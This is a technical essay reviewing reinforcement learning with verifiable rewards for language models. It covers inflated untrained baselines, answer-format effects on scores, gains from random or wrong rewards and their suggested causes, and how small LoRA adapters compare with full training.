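Comparing a trained model with an untrained one overstates the effect of training if the untrained model does badly for reasons that a better prompt could fix. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this objection in a 2025 essay on seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including the one on training with a single example. They compared the papers' scores for untrained models with official figures from Qwen and with standardized evaluations. In most of the papers the reported score for the untrained model was much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced gains as large without changing any weights.

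Wang and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 51.0 per cent on MATH-500, while other published evaluations scored it at about 64 per cent. Measured from the higher score, the gain from training on the wind problem shrinks from 28 points to about 15. But this comparison mixes two evaluation methods, and the method that gives the untrained model a higher score might also do so for the trained one. Measuring the gain properly requires scoring both models in the same way, which Chandak and colleagues did not do.

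The prompt experiment does use one method for both. The untrained 7B model averages 22.4 per cent on the six benchmarks. With the wind problem as an example in the prompt, it averages 37.4 per cent and scores 75.4 per cent on MATH-500. After training on the wind problem, the model averages 40.2 per cent and scores 79.2 per cent on MATH-500. A single example in the prompt therefore raises the average by 15.0 points, compared with 17.8 for training, and it gives higher scores than training on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The choice of example matters a lot, because Qwen's four official examples slightly lower the untrained model's average, to 21.7 per cent.

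Numerical precision also lowers the baseline slightly. The untrained 1.5B model's score of 36.0 per cent on MATH-500 comes from the published 16-bit weights, but the training software saves models in 32-bit format. The untrained model scores 39.6 per cent on MATH-500 and averages 19.6 per cent when saved in that format. Training may therefore not account for about 2 of the 17.4 points that the wind problem adds to the average, or about 4 of the 27.4 points that the entropy bonus adds to MATH-500. The gap between the correct-answer reward and the format reward is unaffected because both trained models were saved in 32-bit.

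### The same answer in a box

Answer format can also inflate scores. A model may state the right answer in plain text, which the scoring program does not read, and after training put the same answer in a box. The check with QwQ-32B ruled out this kind of inflation for MATH-500. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how often it happens on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics.

Lyu took publicly released models from before and after RLVR on mathematics and generated answers with both. Scoring programs copied from public code then graded the answers, and so did a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer whether or not it is in a box. The format share is the part of the gain reported by the copied programs that disappears under the single program:

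$$\text{format share} = \frac{\sum (g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}})}{\sum g_{\text{reported}}}$$

where $g$ is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's, and the sums run over comparisons. Each comparison is one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one copied program.

The main result is a format share of 82 per cent over 46 comparisons, which cover four pairs of 7B models from the SimpleRL releases on the benchmarks MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. A comparison counts only if the copied program reports a clear gain and the single program can read enough answers from both models. On average, the copied programs reported a gain of 22.5 points, of which the single program measured 4.0. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77 per cent.

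None of these models was trained on a single problem, and the 82 per cent does not apply to MATH-500. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models box nearly all the answers they state, and programs that grade only the boxed answer measure almost no format gain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different recipe, the format share was only 2 per cent.

Lyu's study casts doubt on claims that training on a single mathematics problem improves reasoning in other subjects. Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the base models in Lyu's study, and included MMLU-Pro in their tests. Wang and colleagues found that training on the geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 30.2 to 33.4 per cent on ARC-Challenge, while training on the full pool left it at 29.9 per cent. Two of the copied scoring programs measured a gain of 30.6 points there for a Qwen2.5-7B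 pair, but a program that also reads letters in the text measured a gain of 1.0. The three-point gain that Wang and colleagues found could easily come from a change in how the model states its answer.

### The gain beyond format

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for the correct answer to the wind problem raises its score above that of the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on the six-benchmark average. When neither run uses the entropy bonus, the gap in the average is 5.0 points. Training on the geometry problem does better, scoring 8.6 points higher on MATH-500 and 7.0 points higher on the average than a format reward on the full pool.

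Scores during training also suggest that something besides format improved. After 60 steps on the wind problem, the model boxed 97 per cent of its MATH-500 answers and scored 69.8 per cent. After 1,860 steps, it boxed only 94 per cent but scored 74.0 per cent. The score rose similarly when QwQ-32B checked the answers.

These differences are small enough for noise to matter. A score of around 70 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, and the researchers report one score per setting, with no repeated training runs. The gain on AIME 2025, from 4.6 to 7.1 per cent, amounts to less than one question out of 30. Some of the remaining gain on older benchmarks could come from test problems that Qwen memorised in pretraining.

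On the 7B model, training raises the average only 2.8 points more than putting the example in the prompt does. Rewarding correct answers to the single problem thus seems to add about three to seven points to the six-benchmark average of the Qwen2.5-Math models, depending on the model and on whether the baseline is a format reward or a good prompt.

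## Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flip instead of by checking its answers. After 300 steps, its score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from somewhere other than the rewards. Researchers disagree about its source, and in the original study most models outside the Qwen family did not improve this way.

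### Five kinds of reward

Shao and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, the collection that contains the wind problem, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They compared five reward rules.

The majority-vote rule doesn't need an answer key. Before training, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model and used the most common one as the label. For the wrong-answer rule, they kept only the problems where this label was wrong and rewarded responses that matched it. The format rule rewards any response with something inside `\boxed{}`, and the random rule rewards each response with probability one half.

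The table shows the gains on MATH-500, in points. The untrained model scored 49.4 per cent.

| A rollout earns a reward if | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| it matches the majority answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| it matches a common wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| it boxes any answer | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| a coin lands heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The random run improved more slowly than the others but was still improving after step 150, while the format run lost much of its early gain.

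### Information in each kind of reward

A run of 300 steps uses 307,200 coin flips, which have 307,200 bits of entropy. In the earlier notation for the one-bit ceiling, the entropy $H(A)$ of the advantages is near its maximum, but the information they carry about the rule for correct answers, $I(A;F\mid s,h)$, is zero. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that if nothing in the training procedure uses the checker, replacing it with any other checker leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged.

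Majority-vote rewards also contain no outside information about the answers, because the labels come from the model itself. The labels tend to be correct, so training on them can make the model more consistent. Format rewards contain a little information about the format the scoring program requires, although the prompt already asks for a boxed answer.

Rewards for wrong answers contain more information than their name suggests. The researchers needed the answer key to select the majority answers that were wrong, and that selection alone carries up to one bit per problem. The reward also requires a rollout to finish its solution and state a readable answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so that the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. Some answers labelled wrong may also be right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,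 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, cites a dataset built from a model's supposedly wrong answers, of which 16.4 per cent were correct.

Gupta and Joshi also give a formula that separates useless rewards from misleading ones. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $f_-$, whatever the response looks like. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

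$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f_+ + J\,c, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $f_+$ and leaves a signal proportional to $J$. The value of $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin flip, and $-1$ for a checker that rewards every wrong answer and no right one. This inverted checker's verdicts carry the same amount of information as correct ones. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic with inverted rewards, its performance quickly collapsed. The wrong-answer rule in *Spurious Rewards* differs because it rewards one particular wrong answer and no other answer, right or wrong.

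### Models that do not improve

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight more models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo2 families. The 1.5B model improved with random rewards only after 100 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Random, format and wrong-answer rewards barely improved the Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

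The researchers also retested training on the wind problem alone, this time without an entropy bonus. This improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. This suggests that whatever lets Qwen improve with bad rewards also contributes to its large gains from a single example.

Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains depend on the test. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and even the largest of these gains is worth little more than one question.

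### Reasoning in Python

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that training on random rewards might strengthen, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem. It can't run the code, so it predicts the output. For a question about the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, predicted the printed result to 15 decimal places and then gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

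Before training, 65 per cent of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python. It got 60.9 per cent of those right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with Python to as much as 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without Python had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly 10 of the 21.4 points. This estimate assumes that switching to Python helps as much on the problems the model used to answer without it as on the rest.

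The researchers then induced the habit directly by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. It also lowered the score of general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote Python in 92.2 per cent of its responses but did better when it didn't. Nearly all of that model's improvement in training came from problems where it stopped using code.

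Python use only partly explains the gains. When the researchers gave format rewards only to responses without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. But when they restricted wrong-answer rewards in the same way, it gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without the restriction.

The model's starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an online companion to the paper, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards. One such prompt in the paper is the placeholder text that designers use to fill a page. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the apparent gains mostly brought the model up to the score it gets without a chat template. Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* in their critique of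 weak baselines.

### Zero on average

Without clipping, a coin flip pushes the weights in no particular direction. The update from rollout $i$ is $A_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. The coin is independent of what the model wrote, so

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i s_i] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0$$

Each rollout's average advantage is zero because a group's advantages always add up to zero and every rollout has the same chance of each value. For example, if two of eight coins land heads, each rollout has a one-in-four chance of an advantage of +1.73 and a three-in-four chance of −0.58, which average out to zero. The average is still zero if most rollouts are correct, because both the reinforced and the penalised rollouts are then mostly correct.

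Individual updates are not zero, however. When coin flips set the rewards in groups of 16, almost every group contains both heads and tails, and the advantages have an average absolute value of about 0.97. The weights therefore keep moving, but as a random walk.

Shao and colleagues also tried giving random rewards with probabilities other than 0.5. At a probability of 0.001, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in each step earned a reward, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually improved about as much as it did at 0.5. The model stayed unchanged only when the probability was exactly zero.

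### How clipping can add a direction

GRPO's clipping can turn this random walk into a drift. In these runs, the software generated 1,024 rollouts at a time, then updated the weights eight times, using 128 rollouts each time. After the first update, the ratio $\rho$ of each token's new probability to its old one starts to differ from 1.

If $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, clipping removes the push from positive advantages but keeps the push from negative ones. If $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$, it does the opposite. Averaged over the coin flips, the push on a token is

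$$\mu \cdot \begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is half the average size of an advantage. Inside the range, positive and negative pushes still cancel. Outside it, the net push is back towards the old probability.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls this token down. It does pull the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a range of only 0.016 to 0.024, so clipping pulls it back after even a small accidental rise. Shao and colleagues conclude that training on random rewards gradually concentrates probability on what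 was already likely. That helps if the model's most likely approaches tend to produce right answers, as writing Python does for Qwen2.5-Math.

To test this, they turned clipping off in three ways. One was to remove it from the code, and the other two were to change the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts produced only one update, which keeps $\rho$ at 1. The average token probability and the share of Python rose with clipping, but without it the average token probability stayed about the same, and none of the three changes gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. When they repeated the runs with different random seeds, however, some of those with clipping removed from the code still reached high scores. So the gain doesn't require clipping, though clipping may make it more dependable.

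Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they made clipping bias their main explanation and said the gains from random rewards do not reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

### A bias that may be too small

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping cannot explain the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and nearly the same settings, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In repeated runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

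The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than the runs in which the model improved without clipping, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped part points in a random direction at each update and so largely cancels out, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias 17 times smaller would add up to the same size after about 290 independent updates, and the runs by Shao and colleagues had 2,400. However, the factor of 17 is only a minimum, so the real bias could be much smaller.

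Chen and colleagues did find that the model's output became less varied during training with clipping and more varied without it. Scores could rise in both cases, so greater confidence doesn't explain the improvement either.

Their own explanation depends on how strong the model already is. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, they calculate how much of the credit that the correct rollouts should have received is lost when coins replace the checker. Before division by the standard deviation, the average loss is

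$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, that is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards harm stronger models less and are more likely to improve them. But the same expression gives the total credit that a perfect checker would have assigned to the correct rollouts, so random rewards remove all of the signal on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The calculation can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they would rise.

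Chen and colleagues did find gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps when trained with random rewards and no clipping. Its gradients then exploded and its score fell sharply. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount and remained stable. Alibaba's QwQ-32B also made early gains when trained on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve on those harder problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little on the original ones. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed reported gains partly to flawed evaluation.

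### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining and that random rewards help it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama.

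One of the problems asks how many integers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and solved it correctly. Many other questions could begin with those words, so this is hard to explain without memorisation.

The effect disappears on newer tests. Given 60 per cent of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, a collection released in May 2025. This matches the weak results of random rewards on AIME 2025.

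Wu and colleagues tested the explanation on problems that no model could have memorised. They randomly generated arithmetic expressions that take 5 or 10 steps to work out and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any improvement was marginal on 5-step problems and faded on 10-step ones.

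The expressions differ from MATH-500 in more than whether the model has seen them. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and habits that help on competition problems may not help on them. Because the model so rarely got the answer exactly right, Wu and colleagues also replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a score for how close the answer was, which can carry more than one bit per rollout. This may contribute to the advantage of correct rewards over random ones.

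In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. According to the summary by Mao and colleagues, Yan and Li's team swapped internal activations and altered individual neurons to see which layers affected the answers. They concluded that middle layers retrieve memorised answers and later layers adapt to them. They treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a model could also start solving a question for other reasons. They found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributed them to better formatting or unused ability.

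Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, so recall of specific answers can't fully explain its performance. But it stopped using Python when they retold the questions as different stories. It may have memorised ways of solving certain kinds of question as well as particular answers.

### The same coin flips for two models

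Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on freshly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, using versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3.

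OLMo's developers then continued pretraining on a selected mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text, a stage called mid-training. After only 5 billion tokens of this stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 per cent. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. The effect was also unstable across twelve versions from mid-training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding +10 points in only three versions. This instability may explain why Shao and colleagues found so little effect on the released OLMo2 model, though they also used a different test.

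To separate the effect of the model from that of its training data, Mao and colleagues took one version of the model from the end of the main stage and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They collected rollouts from each version and rewarded them by coin flip. They then trained both versions on both sets of rollouts, so that each pair of runs used the same text and rewards. The table shows the results of 16 runs for each combination, with scores in per cent and gains in percentage points.

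| Source of rollouts | Version trained | Before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main stage | End of main stage | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of main stage | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of main stage | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training version gained more from both sets of rollouts. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that strong models have fewer wrong rollouts that a coin flip could reward. This cannot explain the difference here, because both versions trained on the same rollouts. Memorised test questions also probably don't explain it, because the problems were new, although the mid-training data may have contained similar ones.

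The best runs scored far above average, and identifying them requires the correct answers. Choosing the best of 16 runs takes at most four bits, so a few bits of selection can find an update that raises the score by many points among those that random training produces. The average gain is a fairer measure of the effect of random rewards without selection.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems themselves with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With this prompt, the best of 32 runs with random rewards raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run went above 23 per cent. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So the useful information in the prompt was about what kind of response to give, not about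 any particular problem. They accept that the model may simply have learned a better way of producing answers it could already work out.

They report that correct rewards again started to work before random ones in OLMo-3-7B. Large gains from random rewards appeared later in mid-training than in OLMo-2. In the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, correct rewards helped substantially, but random rewards helped little at every stage they tested.

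### What the answer key adds

A gain from random rewards shows that a model can improve by that much on that test without information about which answers are right, but correct rewards may still work differently. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more Python, then used it less as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate, whereas with random rewards it kept using more Python. On the newly generated arithmetic, it reliably beat the best of its 16 earlier attempts only when trained with correct rewards.

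The 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards on MATH-500 is therefore only a rough estimate of how much the answer key improves this model's score. If random rewards help the model recall test answers, the gap underestimates the answer key's benefit on new problems, where recall doesn't help.

The proof also applies to few models. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on older mathematics benchmarks, and even there the result depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues (2026), whose work Mao and colleagues summarise, trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on ordinary chatbot conversations instead of mathematics problems. The model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reasoning training before they improved with random rewards, and the gains in OLMo-2 vary widely from run to run. The evidence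 conflicts for standard Llama 3 models. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did little for them, but Mao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern as OLMo-2 in the test with random tokens.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not by itself show that a new method's reward taught the model anything, because rewards assigned by coin flip can produce the same gain.

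## Low-rank adapters that match full training

Rewards are only one source of the information that training adds to the weights, but all of that information has to fit in the parameters being trained. In 2025, Thinking Machines added a low-rank adapter with about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion weights and trained only the adapter. They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well as when they trained all the weights. Some later studies had similar results, but in others the smallest adapters learned little or nothing.

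### How LoRA works

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where $r$ is the rank. Thinking Machines set the constant $\alpha$ to 32. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together contain $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers.

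For example, some of the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 by 4,096 and have 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for one of these matrices has 8,192 numbers, 0.05 per cent as many, and a rank-256 adapter has 2.1 million, an eighth as many.

At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$. Given an input $x$, the adapter computes one number, $a \cdot x$, and adds $\alpha (a \cdot x)\, b$ to the matrix's output. Each matrix gets its own pair, so a rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has 224 pairs, with about 3 million parameters in total.

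$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the adapter initially changes nothing. While $B$ is small, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, which slows early training. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times the best one for full training, and perhaps fifteen times for very short runs.

The factor $1/r$ keeps the rank from changing the size of the first steps. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one pieces, and the first training step changes each piece by the same amount on average. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so its expected change does not depend on $r$. The early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that Thinking Machines worried that a bug had made the program ignore the rank.

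### Rank 1 against 8 billion weights

Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and on MATH, using a simple policy gradient method that subtracts each group's mean reward. They tried a range of learning rates for every LoRA rank and for full training, because a single shared rate would have favoured either LoRA or full training. At its best learning rate, even the rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full training, within the noise between runs. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full training did.

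They avoided Qwen for these tests because its pretraining included mathematics data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from random rewards show that this precaution was sensible.

A larger test used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, about 103,000 problems generally harder than those in MATH, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens to save time. With the best learning rate for each setting, the reward rose almost identically for every rank and for full training. Scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, which were not in the training data, were also similar. Responses grew longer in both kinds of run, as the models began to backtrack and check their own work.

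Thinking Machines had predicted this result from the number of reward bits, which is far below the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. Where the adapter is placed also matters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion in one supervised comparison). The same was true in reinforcement learning on MATH.

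Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports reproducing the Thinking Machines result on SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps, the average training reward with a rank-1 adapter matched that of full training. Hugging Face used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapter than for full training, in line with the original finding. The comparison covers only reward during training, not scores on new problems.

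### Supervised training can fill an adapter

Low-rank adapters did fall behind in the supervised experiments. Thinking Machines trained models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, for one pass through the Tulu 3 dataset and part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning examples. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full training. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then kept improving, but more slowly, after a point that depended on the rank.

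By a rough count, a rank-1 adapter might be too small to memorise a million responses of 100 tokens each. At about one bit per token, that would take 100 million bits, but a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold only about 6 million.

The contrast between supervised learning and reinforcement learning is less clear than it seems because Thinking Machines measured the two differently. They judged supervised runs by their loss, which measures how well the model predicts every token, including incidental wording, and reinforcement learning runs by the share of correct answers. A model can get worse at predicting wording and still solve as many problems.

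*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. On three reasoning benchmarks, the adapter achieved between 73 and 90 per cent of the gain from full supervised training. A rank-1 adapter can therefore also hold most of the improvement from imitating a stronger model's solutions, though not all of it in this case.

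*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes older supervised results and shows that they vary with the task. The original LoRA paper reported that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full training on GPT-3. Biderman and colleagues later trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, and found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full training. Rank 256 matched full training for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

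### Tests on small models

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) applied LoRA to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the training data of five public models that other teams had fully trained from the same starting model. The Tina models' average scores on six benchmarks ranged from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent, compared with 41.6 to 48.7 per cent for the fully trained models. Four of the five Tina models beat their counterparts, and the fifth was 0.4 points behind. Training and evaluating the best Tina model cost about 9 dollars.

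In a separate comparison on 1,390 problems, the rank made little difference:

| Rank | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47.7% |
| 8 | 47.9% |
| 16 | 48.9% |
| 32 | 48.5% |
| 64 | 47.0% |

These scores come from the best saved version of each run, and the main results use one answer per question. In the rank comparison, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 20.0 to 46.7 per cent, a difference of eight questions out of 30, with no consistent trend across ranks. Other teams trained the full-parameter models with different settings, so the results show that LoRA can be competitive but do not isolate its effect.

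Wang, Asilis and colleagues hypothesize that LoRA quickly teaches the model the form of reasoning that earns rewards, while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. That would fit the large gains in format from training on a single problem.

In a more controlled comparison, Gernitis's Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward: a single score for the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, and a score for every token based on how likely a larger model was to produce it. If the amount of information in the reward determines how much capacity an adapter needs, the per-token reward should require the highest rank.

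A rank-1 adapter scored about as well as full training under two kinds of reward. When the reward depended on the final answer, the adapter scored 55.0 per cent and full training 55.3 per cent, up from 37.5 per cent before training. When every token received a score, the adapter reached 42.7 per cent and full training 42.0 per cent. When each step received a score, every run collapsed, whatever the rank, because the model learned to write more and more steps without ever answering. Gernitis concludes that adapters are limited by the difficulty of optimisation, not by the information content of the reward.

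The experiment is too short to establish this. Each run had 100 steps of 16 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or up to about 2.5 million tokens. At one bit per token, that is close to the roughly 2 million bits that a rank-1 adapter for this model could hold, and much of the information would be redundant, so even the densest reward may never have filled the adapter. The test set also had only 100 problems, and the rank-4 adapter scored just 46.7 per cent with final-answer rewards for no obvious reason, even though each result averages three runs.

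### When rank 1 falls short

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that rank 1 is too small. They trained the same 1.5B model as the Tina team on about 17,400 problems for 1,024 steps, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The first column of figures below gives their reported overall scores, and the second gives the plain average of their results on six benchmarks.

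| Training | Reported overall score | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| Rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Rank 8 | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| Rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Full | 44.9% | 38.8% |

The two columns differ by about six points for the trained models and four for the untrained one, and the paper's description of its scoring does not explain the difference. By either measure, rank 1 did not improve the score and full training did best. But by the plain average, full training gained only 2.2 points and rank 32 gained nothing. With gains this small, it is hard to say what rank the task requires.

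Another problem is that Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and for full training, and only lower rates in their other LoRA tests. If the best rate for LoRA is ten times higher than for full training, this comparison puts LoRA at a disadvantage. But raising the rate might not have helped. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on the same model and a larger model from the same family, and found that higher learning rates often made them worse, while increasing $\alpha$ worked better.

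Some other small adapters also did badly. VeRA, which freezes random matrices and trains only scaling factors, had a reported score of 40.7 per cent. IA³, which rescales the model's internal activations, fell to 22.3 per cent, 18 points below where the model started. A shortage of capacity does not easily explain this drop, since IA³ could have left the model unchanged, though it would explain a failure to improve. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of the weight change separately, scored 46.6 per cent, above full training.

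In the student workshop paper *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) also found that small adapters did poorly. They compared ranks 8, 64 and 256 on five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with each run limited to less than 24 hours on one GPU. Models trained at rank 8 generally improved little. Rank 256 raised the MATH-500 scores of two general-purpose models and of DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's AIME 2024 score also rose, from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent. But the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B collapsed at rank 256, while lower ranks left them roughly unchanged.

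Khan and colleagues conclude that large adapters help general models but can damage specialised ones. They did not compare against full training, because it would not fit in memory, and they do not report trying several learning rates. Their formula for LoRA leaves out the factor $\alpha/r$. If their code did too, raising the rank also made the early steps larger, which could explain both the faster learning and the collapses.

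### When a larger adapter fails

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the opposite pattern on the model Thinking Machines used in its larger test. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. Rank-1 adapters gave good results, but at ranks 128 and 256 the model got almost every answer wrong.

They also measured how many directions each adapter used. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces in perpendicular directions, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of piece $i$. If $p_i$ is that piece's share of the total squared size, the effective rank is

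$$\rho = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

An update spread equally over five directions has an effective rank of 5. If one direction dominates, the value is close to 1.

| Rank | Trained parameters | Average effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 1.0 | 79.3% |
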